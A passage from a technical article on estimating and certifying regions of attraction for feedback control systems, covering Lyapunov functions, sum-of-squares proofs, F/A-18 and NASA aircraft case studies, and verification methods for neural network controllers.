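A trajectory that is still far from the equilibrium after T steps may just be converging slowly, so a proof of failure has to cover all later times. In the cubic system, one state on the trajectory with x'Mx > 1 is enough, because x'Mx can only grow from there.

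A similar argument, based on energy, applies to Sommerer's particle. The height of the landscape at x is (1 − x²)², so the top of the hump has height 1. Friction can only reduce the particle's total energy, the sum of its kinetic energy and its height. Once the particle is on the left with total energy below 1, it cannot cross back to the right. A simulation that reaches such a state shows that the start lies outside the right-hand well's basin, even if the particle is still oscillating.

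Failure is certain once the trajectory enters a forward-invariant set that stays some distance from the equilibrium. The periodic orbits of Cyranka, Church and Lessard are a special case of such a set. If the analyst has not identified such a set, the simulation shows only that the machine did not settle within the simulated time, and the upper bound on r* is provisional.

An engineer can avoid the difficulty by defining failure as an event within a fixed time, such as the pole touching the track. A simulation of that length then shows whether a given start leads to failure. But the set of starts that avoid failure is not the same as the basin, because it may include starts from which the machine drifts away slowly and the pole touches the track after the time limit.

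### Thin channels and holes

Suppose the basin is a disc of radius 1 centred on the equilibrium, except for a straight channel of failing starts that is 0.01 wide and runs from the edge to 0.3 from the equilibrium. The true inscribed radius is 0.3, but the channel covers only 0.2% of the disc and 0.3% of the circle at radius 0.5. Starts near the channel converge slowly, which can guide a gradient search towards it, but a search that begins farther away has little to guide it. If the search misses the channel, it returns a radius near 1, more than three times the true value.

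Over 99% of the starts in the returned ball still converge, so the estimate is quite good for judging how often the machine recovers from a random disturbance of this size. It is badly wrong as a guarantee that the machine recovers from every such disturbance.

A hole is a patch of failing starts surrounded by converging starts. If the closed loop runs in continuous time with smooth dynamics, its basin cannot have one. A closed surface of converging starts would surround any such hole. After some time, the whole surface would have moved into a small ball around the equilibrium in which every state converges. Trajectories never cross or merge, so the states that started inside the surface would still be inside it. They would therefore be in the ball too, and would converge.

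The same argument supports the boundary update. In continuous time, if every starting point on the surface of a ball converges, so does every starting point inside. The analyst still has to show convergence on the whole surface, but does not need to search the interior.

Most learned controllers, however, act at regular time steps and hold the command fixed in between. A machine that passes through a state halfway through a step may therefore move on quite differently from one that starts there. The argument no longer applies, because the state can jump over a surrounding shell of starting states that converge, or two trajectories can merge. Wagemakers describes a step-by-step system in which a small change in a parameter creates islands of one basin inside another.

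A network might handle almost every state well but have a fault in a small patch about 0.31 from the equilibrium, where its command sends the machine out of the basin in one step. A bisection between 0 and 1 first tests the surface of the ball of radius 0.5. If that passes, it moves on to radius 0.75 and never tests the patch. A search over the ball's interior could find the fault, but only if one of its candidates came close enough.

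A sufficiently short time step rules out such holes. Suppose the simulation advances by the rule x_{t+1} = x_t + hF(x_t), and F never differs between two states by more than k times the distance between them. If hk < 1, two different states cannot move to the same next state, and the surface argument applies again. A network whose output changes steeply with the state makes k large, so the condition may fail at the time step the machine uses.

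### Fractal boundaries

The boundary of a basin can be fractal, with fine structure at every magnification. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that when a system has several possible final motions, reliably predicting which one it will reach commonly requires knowing its starting conditions very accurately. They related the required accuracy to the fractal dimension of the boundary.

Sommerer explains how to measure the effect by choosing many random pairs of starts a distance ε apart and finding the fraction f(ε) of pairs whose two starts lead to different final motions. For small ε, this fraction is proportional to ε^α, where the uncertainty exponent α is the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so placing the start ten times more accurately cuts the fraction of pairs with different outcomes to a tenth.

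The boundary for Sommerer's particle is smooth without an outside force. When he adds a regular push of suitable strength, the boundary becomes fractal and α falls to 0.85. Improving the accuracy tenfold then reduces the uncertain fraction sevenfold. Wagemakers lists a two-dimensional system whose boundary has dimension 1.8, so α is 0.2. Reducing the uncertain fraction tenfold in that system requires 100,000 times the accuracy.

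The cause is repeated stretching and folding. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, illustrate this with a rectangle of starting states that the system stretches and folds into an S. Of seven vertical stripes in the rectangle, four leave it after one step, two going to the final motion on the left and two to the one on the right. The other three land back in the rectangle, where the next step divides each into seven thinner stripes in the same way.

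If the seven stripes are equally wide, a fraction (3/7)^k of the rectangle is still undecided after k steps, in stripes 1/7^k as wide as the rectangle. After five steps, 1.4% of the area is undecided, in stripes about 1/17,000 as wide as the rectangle. Comparing how fast the undecided area and the stripe width shrink gives α = 1 − ln 3/ln 7, or about 0.44. The boundary is what remains after infinitely many steps, and close to it the two basins alternate at every scale.

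McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Even a pendulum with friction and a regular push can have one. In Wagemakers's example, such a pendulum has three possible final motions, and every point on the boundary touches all three basins. Grebogi, Kostelich and colleagues (1987) studied a regularly kicked double rotor and found that parts of the boundary with different properties intertwine on arbitrarily fine scales. An exponent measured on one part of a boundary may therefore not apply to another.

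These studies concern oscillators and mathematical maps, so they do not establish how often learned controllers produce fractal boundaries. A pendulum balanced by a continuously acting controller, with two state variables and no outside push, resembles Sommerer's particle before he added the push. Machines with more joints, or with controllers that act in steps, allow more stretching and folding.

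Even with a fractal boundary, the largest inscribed ball has a positive radius, because an asymptotically stable equilibrium always has some ball of converging starts around it. Sommerer notes that most places near the two final motions of his particle are still safe. But the search becomes less reliable near a fractal boundary, where L_T can have peaks at every scale and the gradient at one start poorly predicts L_T at starts a short distance away. The nearest failing start may lie in a very thin stripe, so the search is likely to miss it and overestimate the radius.

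Small simulation errors can also change the outcome of a start near the boundary, but they change the upper bound on r* only slightly. Sommerer explains that each computed trajectory of a chaotic system approximates a real trajectory with a slightly different start. So if the simulation shows a failure, a true failing start lies close by.

### Riddled basins

In a riddled basin, every point has starting states from another basin arbitrarily close to it. No ball, however small, would fit inside such a basin, so every inner estimate of it would be wrong.

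Sommerer recounts that the mathematician James Alexander noticed two attractors (sets of states on which motions settle) that appeared to cross in a computer picture. Alexander and his collaborators then proved that each attractor's basin was full of holes belonging to the other's. *The occurrence of riddled basins and blowout bifurcations* (2021) credits them with giving the conditions for riddling in a 1992 paper. *Intermingled Basins for the Triangle Map* (Alexander, Hunt and colleagues, 1996) proves an extreme case with three attractors, in which any open region that contains a positive area of one basin also contains a positive area of the other two.

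In 1993, Sommerer and Edward Ott found the effect in a mechanical system, although some mathematicians and physicists had suspected that it came from an unusual feature of Alexander's equations and would not occur in mechanics. Their system was a particle moving in two dimensions over a landscape with mirror symmetry, subject to friction and a regular push. Because of the symmetry, a particle that starts on the mirror line with no sideways speed stays on the line, and its motion there is chaotic. On average, this motion draws nearby particles towards the line only weakly, and parts of it can push them away.

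Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996) trace the start of riddling to the moment a single periodic orbit within the chaotic motion begins to repel sideways. A particle may come near such an orbit and leave for the other basin, however close to the line it starts.

The basin of an asymptotically stable equilibrium cannot be riddled if the closed loop is continuous. Asymptotic stability guarantees that some small ball B around the equilibrium lies inside the basin. Any start that converges reaches the interior of B after a finite time T. The state at time T depends continuously on the start, so all sufficiently close starts are also in B at time T and converge too. Every converging start therefore has a ball of converging starts around it.

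*Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion. Riddled basins occur only for attractors in a weaker sense, which draw in a substantial share of starts but not every nearby start. They also require a smooth surface that no trajectory leaves once on it, such as the mirror line with zero sideways speed, and most ordinary systems have no such surface. Riddling is therefore a much smaller concern than thin channels or holes for a network that holds a machine at rest, though it could matter for a controller that has to keep a machine in chaotic motion.

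### When a ball deserves to be called inner

An analyst can call a region an inner approximation once a proof covers every starting state in it. Seiler and colleagues use a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the set where V ≤ γ is bounded, and V decreases along the motion everywhere in that set except at the equilibrium, then the whole set lies in the basin, and so does any ball inside it. The proof doesn't depend on a simulation time, a tolerance or a search.

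Simulations can also contribute to a proof if the analyst has proved that every state within √δ of the equilibrium converges, and has a guaranteed upper bound on L_T over the whole ball that does not exceed δ. The machine then converges from every start in the ball, because at step T it is within √δ of the equilibrium. The analyst must also allow for numerical errors in the simulation. A gradient search provides neither the proof nor the bound. The highest value of L_T it finds may be below the true maximum, so it cannot serve as a guaranteed upper bound.

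One way to obtain the upper bound is to limit how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. For the cubic system in two dimensions with M equal to the identity, the basin is the disc of radius 1, and inside it the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(2t) in time t. Suppose the analyst has already proved that the disc of radius 0.1 lies in the basin, and a simulation with T = 5 ends within 0.05 of the equilibrium. Then every trajectory that starts within 0.05 · e^(−10) (about two millionths) of the simulated starting point must end inside the smaller disc.

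Covering the disc of radius 0.9 with such neighbourhoods would take about 250 billion simulations, and each extra state variable would multiply that number by several hundred thousand. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that neighbouring trajectories always separate at the fastest possible rate, while most of them draw closer together. A Lyapunov function avoids this accumulated separation because its conditions concern the direction of motion at each state, not where a long trajectory ends.

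## How does a Lyapunov function prove convergence from a whole region?

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is smallest at the equilibrium. If the closed-loop system decreases this number from every other state in a suitable region, every trajectory that starts in the region converges to the equilibrium.

### The theorem and its proof

Along a trajectory of dx/dt = F(x), a smooth function V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·F(x). Seiler and colleagues use the theorem in the following form. Suppose that

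- V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for every other x,
- the sublevel set Ω_γ = {x : V(x) ≤ γ} is bounded, and
- ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 for every x in Ω_γ except 0.

Then every trajectory that starts in Ω_γ stays there and converges to the equilibrium. Ω_γ is therefore forward-invariant and lies inside the basin.

A trajectory can leave Ω_γ only by crossing the surface V = γ towards larger values of V. V decreases along the motion at every point of that surface, so no trajectory can leave. Because Ω_γ is bounded, a trajectory that starts inside it also stays bounded.

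V therefore keeps falling, and since it cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states where c ≤ V ≤ γ. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so V would fall at a rate of at least some m > 0. It would then drop below c after slightly more than (γ − c)/m time units, which is a contradiction. So c is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium, the only point where V is zero.

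The argument covers every starting state in Ω_γ because it doesn't depend on a particular trajectory. An analyst who has the formula for F only needs to check an inequality at each state. For a controller that acts in time steps, the inequality becomes V(f_π(x)) < V(x), and a similar argument works if f_π is continuous.

The certified region has to be a sublevel set of V. Even if V decreases at every state in some other region, a trajectory may leave that region, and V may then increase. In the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, for example, the squared distance from the origin is decreasing at the state (0, 5), but that state lies outside the closed orbit and its trajectory diverges.

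### How the choice of V limits the result

In the cubic system with a known basin, F(x) = −(1 − x'Mx)x. With V = x'Mx, the rate of change is

∇V·F = −2V(1 − V),

which is negative whenever V is between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applies to every sublevel set with γ < 1. Each state in the basin has x'Mx < 1 and so lies in one of these sets, which means that V certifies the whole basin. The set with γ = 1 fails the test, as it should, because its boundary consists of other equilibria.

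With V = x'x, the squared distance from the equilibrium, the rate is −2x'x(1 − x'Mx), which is also negative throughout the basin except at the equilibrium. But the sublevel sets are balls, and a ball passes the test only if it fits inside the ellipsoid x'Mx < 1. This function therefore certifies only balls of radius less than 1/√λ_max, the radius of the largest ball that fits in the ellipsoid.

When M is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the start (0.9, 0) converges, and x'x decreases all along its trajectory. The proved region still excludes it, because the circle through it also passes through (0, 0.9), which diverges. A proved region can be much smaller than the basin simply because the analyst chose a function whose sublevel sets have the wrong shape.

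The usual automatic way to choose V has this weakness. When the eigenvalues of the linearised closed-loop matrix A all have negative real parts, an analyst can solve A'P + PA = −I for P and use V = x'Px, which always certifies some region around the equilibrium. For the cubic system, A is −I, so P is ½I for every M. V is then half the squared distance to the equilibrium, and the proof covers only the inscribed ball.

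### Functions that describe the exact basin

Converse theorems start from a stable system and show that a Lyapunov function exists. One construction charges the closed loop a running cost h(x), positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and adds it up along the trajectory from x:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ h(g_t(x)) dt.

As the state moves, V, the integral of h over the rest of the trajectory, decreases at the rate h, so ∇V·F = −h. For a suitable h, V is finite at every starting state in the basin and grows without limit towards the edge, where trajectories take longer and longer to come near the equilibrium. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) calls a Lyapunov function maximal if its sublevel sets are closed, bounded subsets of the basin that together fill it.

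An infinite value is awkward to compute with, so the next step is to set W = 1 − e^(−V) inside the basin and W = 1 outside. The basin is then exactly the set where W < 1, and inside it W satisfies

∇W·F = −h(x)(1 − W).

This is a form of Zubov's equation. In the cubic system, the cost h = 2x'Mx gives V = −ln(1 − x'Mx) and W = x'Mx, the function used above to certify the whole basin.

Zubov's equation involves only F and h, not trajectories, but it is a partial differential equation with as many variables as the machine has states, and its solution rarely has an explicit formula. In *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction*, Jones and Peet (2021) replace the equation with an inequality. They take h(x) = λ‖x‖^(2k) and assume that the basin is bounded, that F is smooth enough, and that states near the equilibrium converge to it exponentially.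 They prove that if λ and k are large enough, the change in W between any two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This makes W easier to approximate with polynomials.

The one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows why λ matters. With k = 1, the formula gives W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(λ/2). This equals x² inside the basin when λ = 2, but its slope becomes infinite at the edge when λ = 1.

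Let J be any smooth function on a closed, bounded region that contains the basin. Suppose that ∇J·F ≤ −λ‖x‖^(2k)(1 − J) throughout the region, that J ≥ 1 on its boundary, and that J(0) ≥ 0. Jones and Peet prove that J is then at least as large as W everywhere in the region. Any state with J < 1 therefore has W < 1 and lies in the basin. A poor approximation of W shrinks this certified set but never makes it include states outside the basin. Jones and Peet compute such functions as polynomials and prove that, as the degree rises, the volume of the certified set approaches the volume of the basin. They know of no earlier numerical method with a proof of this kind. The result concerns only the limit, however. If a computer can handle only degree four or six, the certified set is still valid but may miss much of the basin.

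A converse theorem guarantees that a Lyapunov function exists, but not that it has a convenient form. Liu cites a system of two cubic equations that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even though all its trajectories converge to the origin. He uses a neural Lyapunov function to certify a region for an extension of this system. But Jones and Peet also cite results showing that if convergence near the equilibrium is exponential, some polynomial can always prove it locally.

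### Checking the inequality with sums of squares

The theorem requires an inequality at infinitely many states. If V and F are polynomials, so is ∇V·F, and algebra can replace checking state by state. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere. For example,

x² − 4xy + 7y² = (x − 2y)² + 3y².

A computer finds such decompositions by writing the polynomial as z'Qz, where z lists products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that v'Qv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For x⁴ − x² + 1, take z = (1, x, x²). One suitable family of matrices is

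Q = [1, 0, q; 0, −1 − 2q, 0; q, 0, 1],

with the rows separated by semicolons. Every q gives the same polynomial, but Q is positive semidefinite only for q between −1 and −½. At q = −1 the decomposition is (x² − 1)² + x². Looking for a suitable Q is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which reliable software exists.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so the inequality may hold even if the program finds no decomposition.

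V has to decrease only inside Ω_γ, so the analyst also needs a way to ignore the states outside. The solution is a multiplier s, which is itself a sum of squares. The program looks for an s such that

−∇V·F − εx'x − s·(γ − V)

is a sum of squares, where ε is a small positive number. Inside Ω_γ, the term s·(γ − V) is at least zero, so −∇V·F has to be at least εx'x. Outside, γ − V is negative and the condition no longer forces V to decrease.

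For the cubic system with V = x'Mx, the multiplier s = 2V works, because

−∇V·F = 2V(γ − V) + 2(1 − γ)V.

If γ < 1, the last term is positive away from the equilibrium, which allows a small ε. Anyone can check this proof by expanding the brackets, and it holds in any number of dimensions.

A program that doesn't know the structure of the system has to search for the same proof among all polynomials of the chosen degree. With n variables and a polynomial of degree 2d, the matrix Q has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. For eight variables and degree eight, Q has 495 rows, which Seiler and colleagues put at or near the limit of solvers at the time. With 16 variables, Q would have 4,845 rows and almost a hundred times as many entries. *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2010) estimates that this growth limits the method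 to about 8 to 10 states and polynomial models of low degree. The worst-case search of Havens and colleagues handled the same cubic system in 1,000 dimensions, but it didn't provide a proof.

### Searching for a better V

Ideally, the program would find both V and the multiplier s. But the condition contains their product sV, so the problem is not convex when both are unknown. Seiler and colleagues therefore alternate between them. They measure progress by the size of an ellipsoid p(x) ≤ β, where p(x) = x'Nx is chosen in advance to set the shape and β sets the size. Starting with the V from the linearisation, they repeat three steps.

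1. Keep V and find the largest γ for which some multiplier proves that V decreases on Ω_γ.
2. Keep V and γ and find the largest β for which a second multiplier proves that the ellipsoid lies inside Ω_γ.
3. Keep γ, β and both multipliers, and find a new V that satisfies all the conditions.

They stop when β no longer grows. The old V already satisfies the conditions in step 3, so the solver could return it, but it usually returns a different one because solvers of this type tend to find solutions in the middle of the permitted set. The new V satisfies the conditions with some margin, which lets γ and β grow in the next round. Seiler and colleagues describe this explanation as informal, and the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best V.

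The ellipsoid only has to fit inside a sublevel set of V, and trajectories may leave the ellipsoid before they converge, as some that start in the proved disc do in the reversed Van der Pol oscillator.

Ellipsoids are easy to report and compare, but they leave out part of Ω_γ, all of which the proof certifies.

### Bounding the largest ellipsoid from both sides

Let β* be the size of the largest ellipsoid of the chosen shape that lies inside the basin. The Lyapunov proof gives a lower bound on β*, and Seiler and colleagues' Monte Carlo search gives an upper bound by shrinking an ellipsoid each time a trajectory starting on its surface diverges.

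At each diverging start, they multiply β by 0.995. A smaller factor would reduce β faster but could leave the final bound less accurate. With 0.995, the step size alone adds at most about half a per cent to the bound.

Finding the last few diverging starts can be much harder. In the cubic system with M = diag(1, …, 1, 4), when the ellipsoid (here a ball) has a β 1% above β*, about 7% of the starts on its surface diverge in two dimensions, but only about one in 1.4 million does in seven. A random search may therefore stop well above β* even after millions of simulations. A gradient search for failing starts can also supply the upper bound and might need fewer simulations.

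### The falling leaf of the F/A-18

Under its original control law, the F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, could enter a motion that pilots call the falling leaf. The aircraft rolls back and forth at up to about 120 degrees per second and yaws at up to about 50, its nose swings far above and below the direction of flight, and it loses lift. According to FlightGlobal, a Navy and Marine Corps test team estimated that at least eight F/A-18s had crashed because of this and other out-of-control events. Some pilots mistook the motion for a spin and switched on an automatic spin recovery mode, which delayed the recovery.

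The Navy and Boeing revised the control law in 2001. The revised law damps the sideways oscillation by moving the ailerons based on estimates of the sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side) and its rate of change. It suppressed the falling leaf in aggressive flight tests.

Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011), in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, tested whether analysis could distinguish the two laws. Engineers normally validate a flight control law with linear analysis at many flight conditions, supplemented by random simulations of the full equations. The classical linear measures are the gain and phase margins, which give the change in the strength or timing of the feedback that would make the linearised loop unstable. These margins were similar for the two laws. A more advanced linear method, which considers several changes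 to the model at once, favoured the revised law. But the linearised models cannot produce a falling leaf, as a companion paper by Chakraborty and colleagues reports, so the linear results are hard to interpret.

For the nonlinear comparison, the team used a cubic polynomial model of the aircraft in a steady turn at a 60-degree bank. The model has seven states: sideslip, roll rate, yaw rate, bank angle, angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air, seen from the side), pitch rate and one state inside the controller. The matrix N scales each state by roughly the largest deviation expected in flight, which is 25 degrees for the angle of attack and 5 degrees for sideslip.

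The table gives the bounds on β* that Seiler and colleagues report. The figures in brackets are the ellipsoid's half-width in angle of attack for each β.

| Bound | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, V from the linearisation | 0.0000805 (2.6°) | 0.000191 (4.0°) |
| Lower, best quadratic V found | 0.00345 (16.8°) | 0.00943 (27.8°) |
| Lower, best quartic V found | 0.0124 (31.9°) | 0.0253 (45.6°) |
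| Upper, 2 million simulations per law | 0.0156 (35.8°) | 0.0295 (49.2°) |

The V from the linearisation proves very little, because its lower bounds are 150 to 200 times smaller than the upper bounds. Improving the quadratic V took several minutes. The quartic V, which contains terms up to the fourth power, took seven hours for the original law and five for the revised one.

With the quartic V, the lower bound for the revised law, 0.0253, is above the upper bound for the original law, 0.0156. This is good evidence that the revision helped, because a missed diverging start could only have made the upper bound for the original law too high. With the quadratic V, the ranges overlap, so β* could have been larger for either law.

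The result holds for the largest ellipsoid of one shape, in one flight condition, and for a polynomial model. The ellipsoids extend partly beyond the range over which that model was fitted. The result doesn't prove that the revised law recovers from every state that the original law does. The team also knew about the falling leaf before starting the study. The study therefore shows that the method can distinguish a weak control law from a better one, but not that engineers using it in the 1980s would have found the problem.

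### NASA's transport model

Chakraborty and colleagues also applied the method to NASA's Generic Transport Model, a remote-controlled aircraft 5.5% of the size of an airliner. They began with a simplified model with two states, angle of attack and pitch rate. In that model, linear and nonlinear trajectories looked much alike, and the basin contained the whole range over which the model was valid.

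They then added a cubic term that weakens the damping at high pitch rates, to illustrate the effect rather than to model the real aircraft. The term's derivative is zero at the equilibrium, where the pitch rate is zero, so the linearisation, with eigenvalues −3.80 ± 6.44i, did not change. But many trajectories now diverged. The proof with a quartic V established convergence from an ellipse with half-widths of 26.5 degrees in angle of attack and 66.3 degrees per second in pitch rate. An unstable trajectory almost touched this ellipse, so one of the same shape could hardly have been larger.

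When the team halved the weight given to angle of attack relative to pitch rate, the proved ellipse was narrower but its area was about 60% larger. Its half-widths were 23.9 degrees in angle of attack and 119 degrees per second in pitch rate. The shape affects the result even when the proof is nearly perfect for each shape. An engineer who cares mainly about recovery from high angles of attack might still prefer the first ellipse.

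The more realistic test used four states (airspeed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle) and a controller that moves the elevator in proportion to the pitch rate. The aircraft flew level at 45 m/s, without the added cubic term. The best quadratic V gave a lower bound of 0.361, and a quartic V raised it to 3.36. The Monte Carlo search gave an upper bound of 3.76.

The bounds correspond to half-widths of 36.7 and 38.8 degrees in angle of attack. If a gust raises the angle of attack to 30 degrees and leaves the aircraft pitching at 20 degrees per second, with airspeed and pitch angle unchanged, the state lies inside the proved ellipsoid. In the polynomial model, the controller is then certain to return the aircraft to level flight.

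### What the remaining gap means

The largest ellipsoid of the chosen shape lies between the two bounds. For the transport model, the outer ellipsoid is about 6% wider than the inner one in every direction. For the F/A-18, the difference is about 12% under the original law and 8% under the revised one. Chakraborty and colleagues consider the problem solved for engineering purposes when the bounds are this close.

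The difference is larger in volume because it multiplies across the dimensions. The outer ellipsoid has about 1.25 times the volume of the inner one for the transport model, and about 2.2 times for the original F/A-18 law with its seven states.

The bounds alone are not enough to tell whether the gap comes from the proof or the simulations. The proven region may be too small because V has too low a degree, because the alternating search has settled on a poor V, or because a true inequality isn't a sum of squares. The upper bound may be too high because the simulations have missed rare diverging starts. Raising the degree of V can raise the lower bound but takes much more computing time, and running more simulations can reduce the upper bound.

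Even if the gap closed completely, the analyst would know only the largest ellipsoid of one shape. At least one start on the outer ellipsoid's surface diverges, but many starts beyond it may converge, so the outer ellipsoid does not necessarily enclose the basin.

The method also requires the closed-loop dynamics to be polynomial. Chakraborty and colleagues could approximate sines, cosines and tables of aerodynamic data fairly well with polynomials, but their procedure could not handle actuator saturation, where a control surface can move no further. Saturation creates a sharp corner in the dynamics that no polynomial can reproduce exactly, and a typical neural network controller has a corner like this for every neuron.

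## How can a condition be checked at every state when the controller is a neural network?

To certify a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function V, an analyst has to show that V decreases at every state in the set except the equilibrium. The change in V is g(x) = ∇V(x)·F(x) in continuous time, where it is a rate, and g(x) = V(f_π(x)) − V(x) over one step in discrete time. With a neural network in the loop, g is usually not a polynomial, so the sum-of-squares test does not apply directly. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the condition at every required state, usually by computing guaranteed bounds on g.

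### From a grid to a proof

The simplest proof uses a bound on how fast g can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g in the maximum norm if |g(x) − g(y)| is at most L times the largest difference between corresponding coordinates of x and y. Suppose L = 10. The analyst divides a unit cube of states into small cubes with sides of 0.02 and evaluates g at the centre of each. Every state is within 0.01 of some centre in each coordinate, so g differs from its value at that centre by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If g is below −0.1 at all the centres, it is negative throughout the unit cube.

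Checking a grid with 50 values for each of n state variables takes 50^n evaluations, which is 2,500 in two dimensions and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in six. At a million evaluations per second, the check takes a little over four hours in six dimensions and about 3,000 years in ten.

The proof also needs a guaranteed upper bound on L. Comparing g at sampled states gives only a lower bound, because a steeper slope may lie between the samples. For a network, the analyst can get an upper bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This bound is often far too large, and doubling it multiplies the number of grid points by 2^n.

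Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid a loose constant by building networks whose Lipschitz constant the designer fixes before training. They note that this makes the networks somewhat less flexible, but that any Lyapunov function can be scaled down to meet the limit. But scaling alone does not reduce the computation needed for a grid proof, because it shrinks g and L by the same factor.

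A uniform grid wastes evaluations where g is far below zero. Branch and bound starts with one large box and computes an upper bound on g over it. If the bound is negative, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise the program splits the box in two and repeats the check on each part, so small boxes appear only where g is close to zero or hard to bound.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For a box with midpoint m and half-widths v_i, Wei and colleagues use the slope of g at the midpoint as well as its value:

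g(x) ≤ g(m) + Σ |∂g/∂x_i(m)| v_i + ½H‖v‖²,

where H limits the second derivatives of g. To make the bounds 100 times tighter, a method based on L alone needs boxes 100 times narrower. With the slope, boxes ten times narrower are enough, because the uncertain term shrinks with the square of the width. The formula requires g to be smooth, and the worst-case number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of states.

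### Why the equilibrium needs its own proof

At the equilibrium g is zero, so the margin that a grid relies on vanishes there. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the rate is g = −2x²(1 − x²), which is about −0.02 at x = 0.1 and −0.0002 at x = 0.01. With one fixed L, the grid spacing has to shrink with the square of the distance from the equilibrium. With a separate L for each small region, the spacing only has to shrink in proportion to the distance, because g is also flatter near the equilibrium. But however small the boxes become, some states closer to the equilibrium remain unproved.

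Most verifiers therefore leave out a small hole around the equilibrium. The remaining proof shows that trajectories reach and stay in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the hole, but they might circle there forever without converging to the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues prove a result of this kind, that the state ends up within a fixed distance of the equilibrium. Full convergence may be impossible for their machines, because the disturbances they face may persist even at the equilibrium.

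Without disturbances, the quadratic function x'Px from the linearisation, where A'P + PA = −I, can close the hole. Suppose the analyst has proved that the remainder r(x) = F(x) − Ax satisfies ‖r(x)‖ ≤ k‖x‖² near zero, and let p be the largest eigenvalue of P. The function then changes at the rate

−‖x‖² + 2x'P r(x) ≤ −‖x‖²(1 − 2kp‖x‖),

which is negative whenever 0 < ‖x‖ < 1/(2kp). This inequality covers all the states in a small ball at once. The two proofs join if some sublevel set of x'Px inside the ball contains the small set that trajectories reach under V. The argument needs a controller that is smooth at the equilibrium, so it fails for a network with a corner exactly there.

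### Bounding a network by hand

For example, a machine with dx/dt = x + u drifts away from zero unless the controller acts. Its controller is a network of two rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron, and computes u = −2max(0, x) + 2max(0, −x), which equals −2x. With V = x²/2, V changes at the rate g = x(x + u). The task is to prove that g is negative for every x from 0.5 to 1.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range.

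- The first neuron outputs between 0.5 and 1, and the second outputs 0.
- The command u is therefore between −2 and −1.
- The sum x + u is between 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and 1 − 1 = 0.
- The product x(x + u) is between −1.5 and 0.

The upper bound is 0, so the proof fails. Splitting the range at 0.75 gives tighter bounds. For x from 0.5 to 0.75, u lies between −1.5 and −1, x + u is at most −0.25, and g is at most 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125. For x from 0.75 to 1, the same steps show that g is at most −0.375. Both bounds are negative, so the claim holds over the whole range.

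The first attempt failed because interval arithmetic can pair x = 1 with the value of u at x = 0.5. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how u depends on x by carrying linear functions of x through the network instead of plain numbers. In the example it finds u = −2x, so x + u = −x, which is at most −0.5. This gives g ≤ −0.25 without a split.

A neuron whose input z may be positive or negative has a corner that no single line can follow. If z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the verifier encloses the neuron between two lines:

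αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

For l = −1 and h = 1, the upper line is 0.5 too high at z = 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. The verifier can remove the error for one neuron by treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. In the worst case, splitting N neurons this way produces 2^N cases.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps and bounds many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bound and uses a second set of numbers, β, to account for the splits it has already made.

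Precision also depends on how the analyst writes a formula. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example that amounts to bounding 2a(b + a(d + ½)) with a between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and d between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2a²d + 2ab + a², and the upper bound rises to 1.5, because a now appears in more places and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it varied independently.

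### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver can check the condition by searching for a state in the region where g ≥ 0. If it proves that no such state exists, V decreases everywhere in the region. The solver dReal handles sines, exponentials and the smooth activation functions of many networks. It computes intervals for each part of the formula, discards parts of the box that cannot contain such a state, and splits what is left.

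dReal uses a tolerance δ to avoid splitting forever. It either proves that no violation exists or reports that one exists when the conditions are relaxed by δ, so a reported violation may be a false alarm. Close to the equilibrium, g is always within δ of zero, so false alarms are unavoidable and the analyst has to leave a region around it unchecked. Wei and colleagues add that dReal uses the values of functions but not their slopes, and runs only on ordinary processors.

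### Mixed-integer programming

An optimiser can also look for the largest value of g directly. For a ReLU neuron with input z between l < 0 and h > 0, a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is active. Four inequalities then describe the output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ha, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

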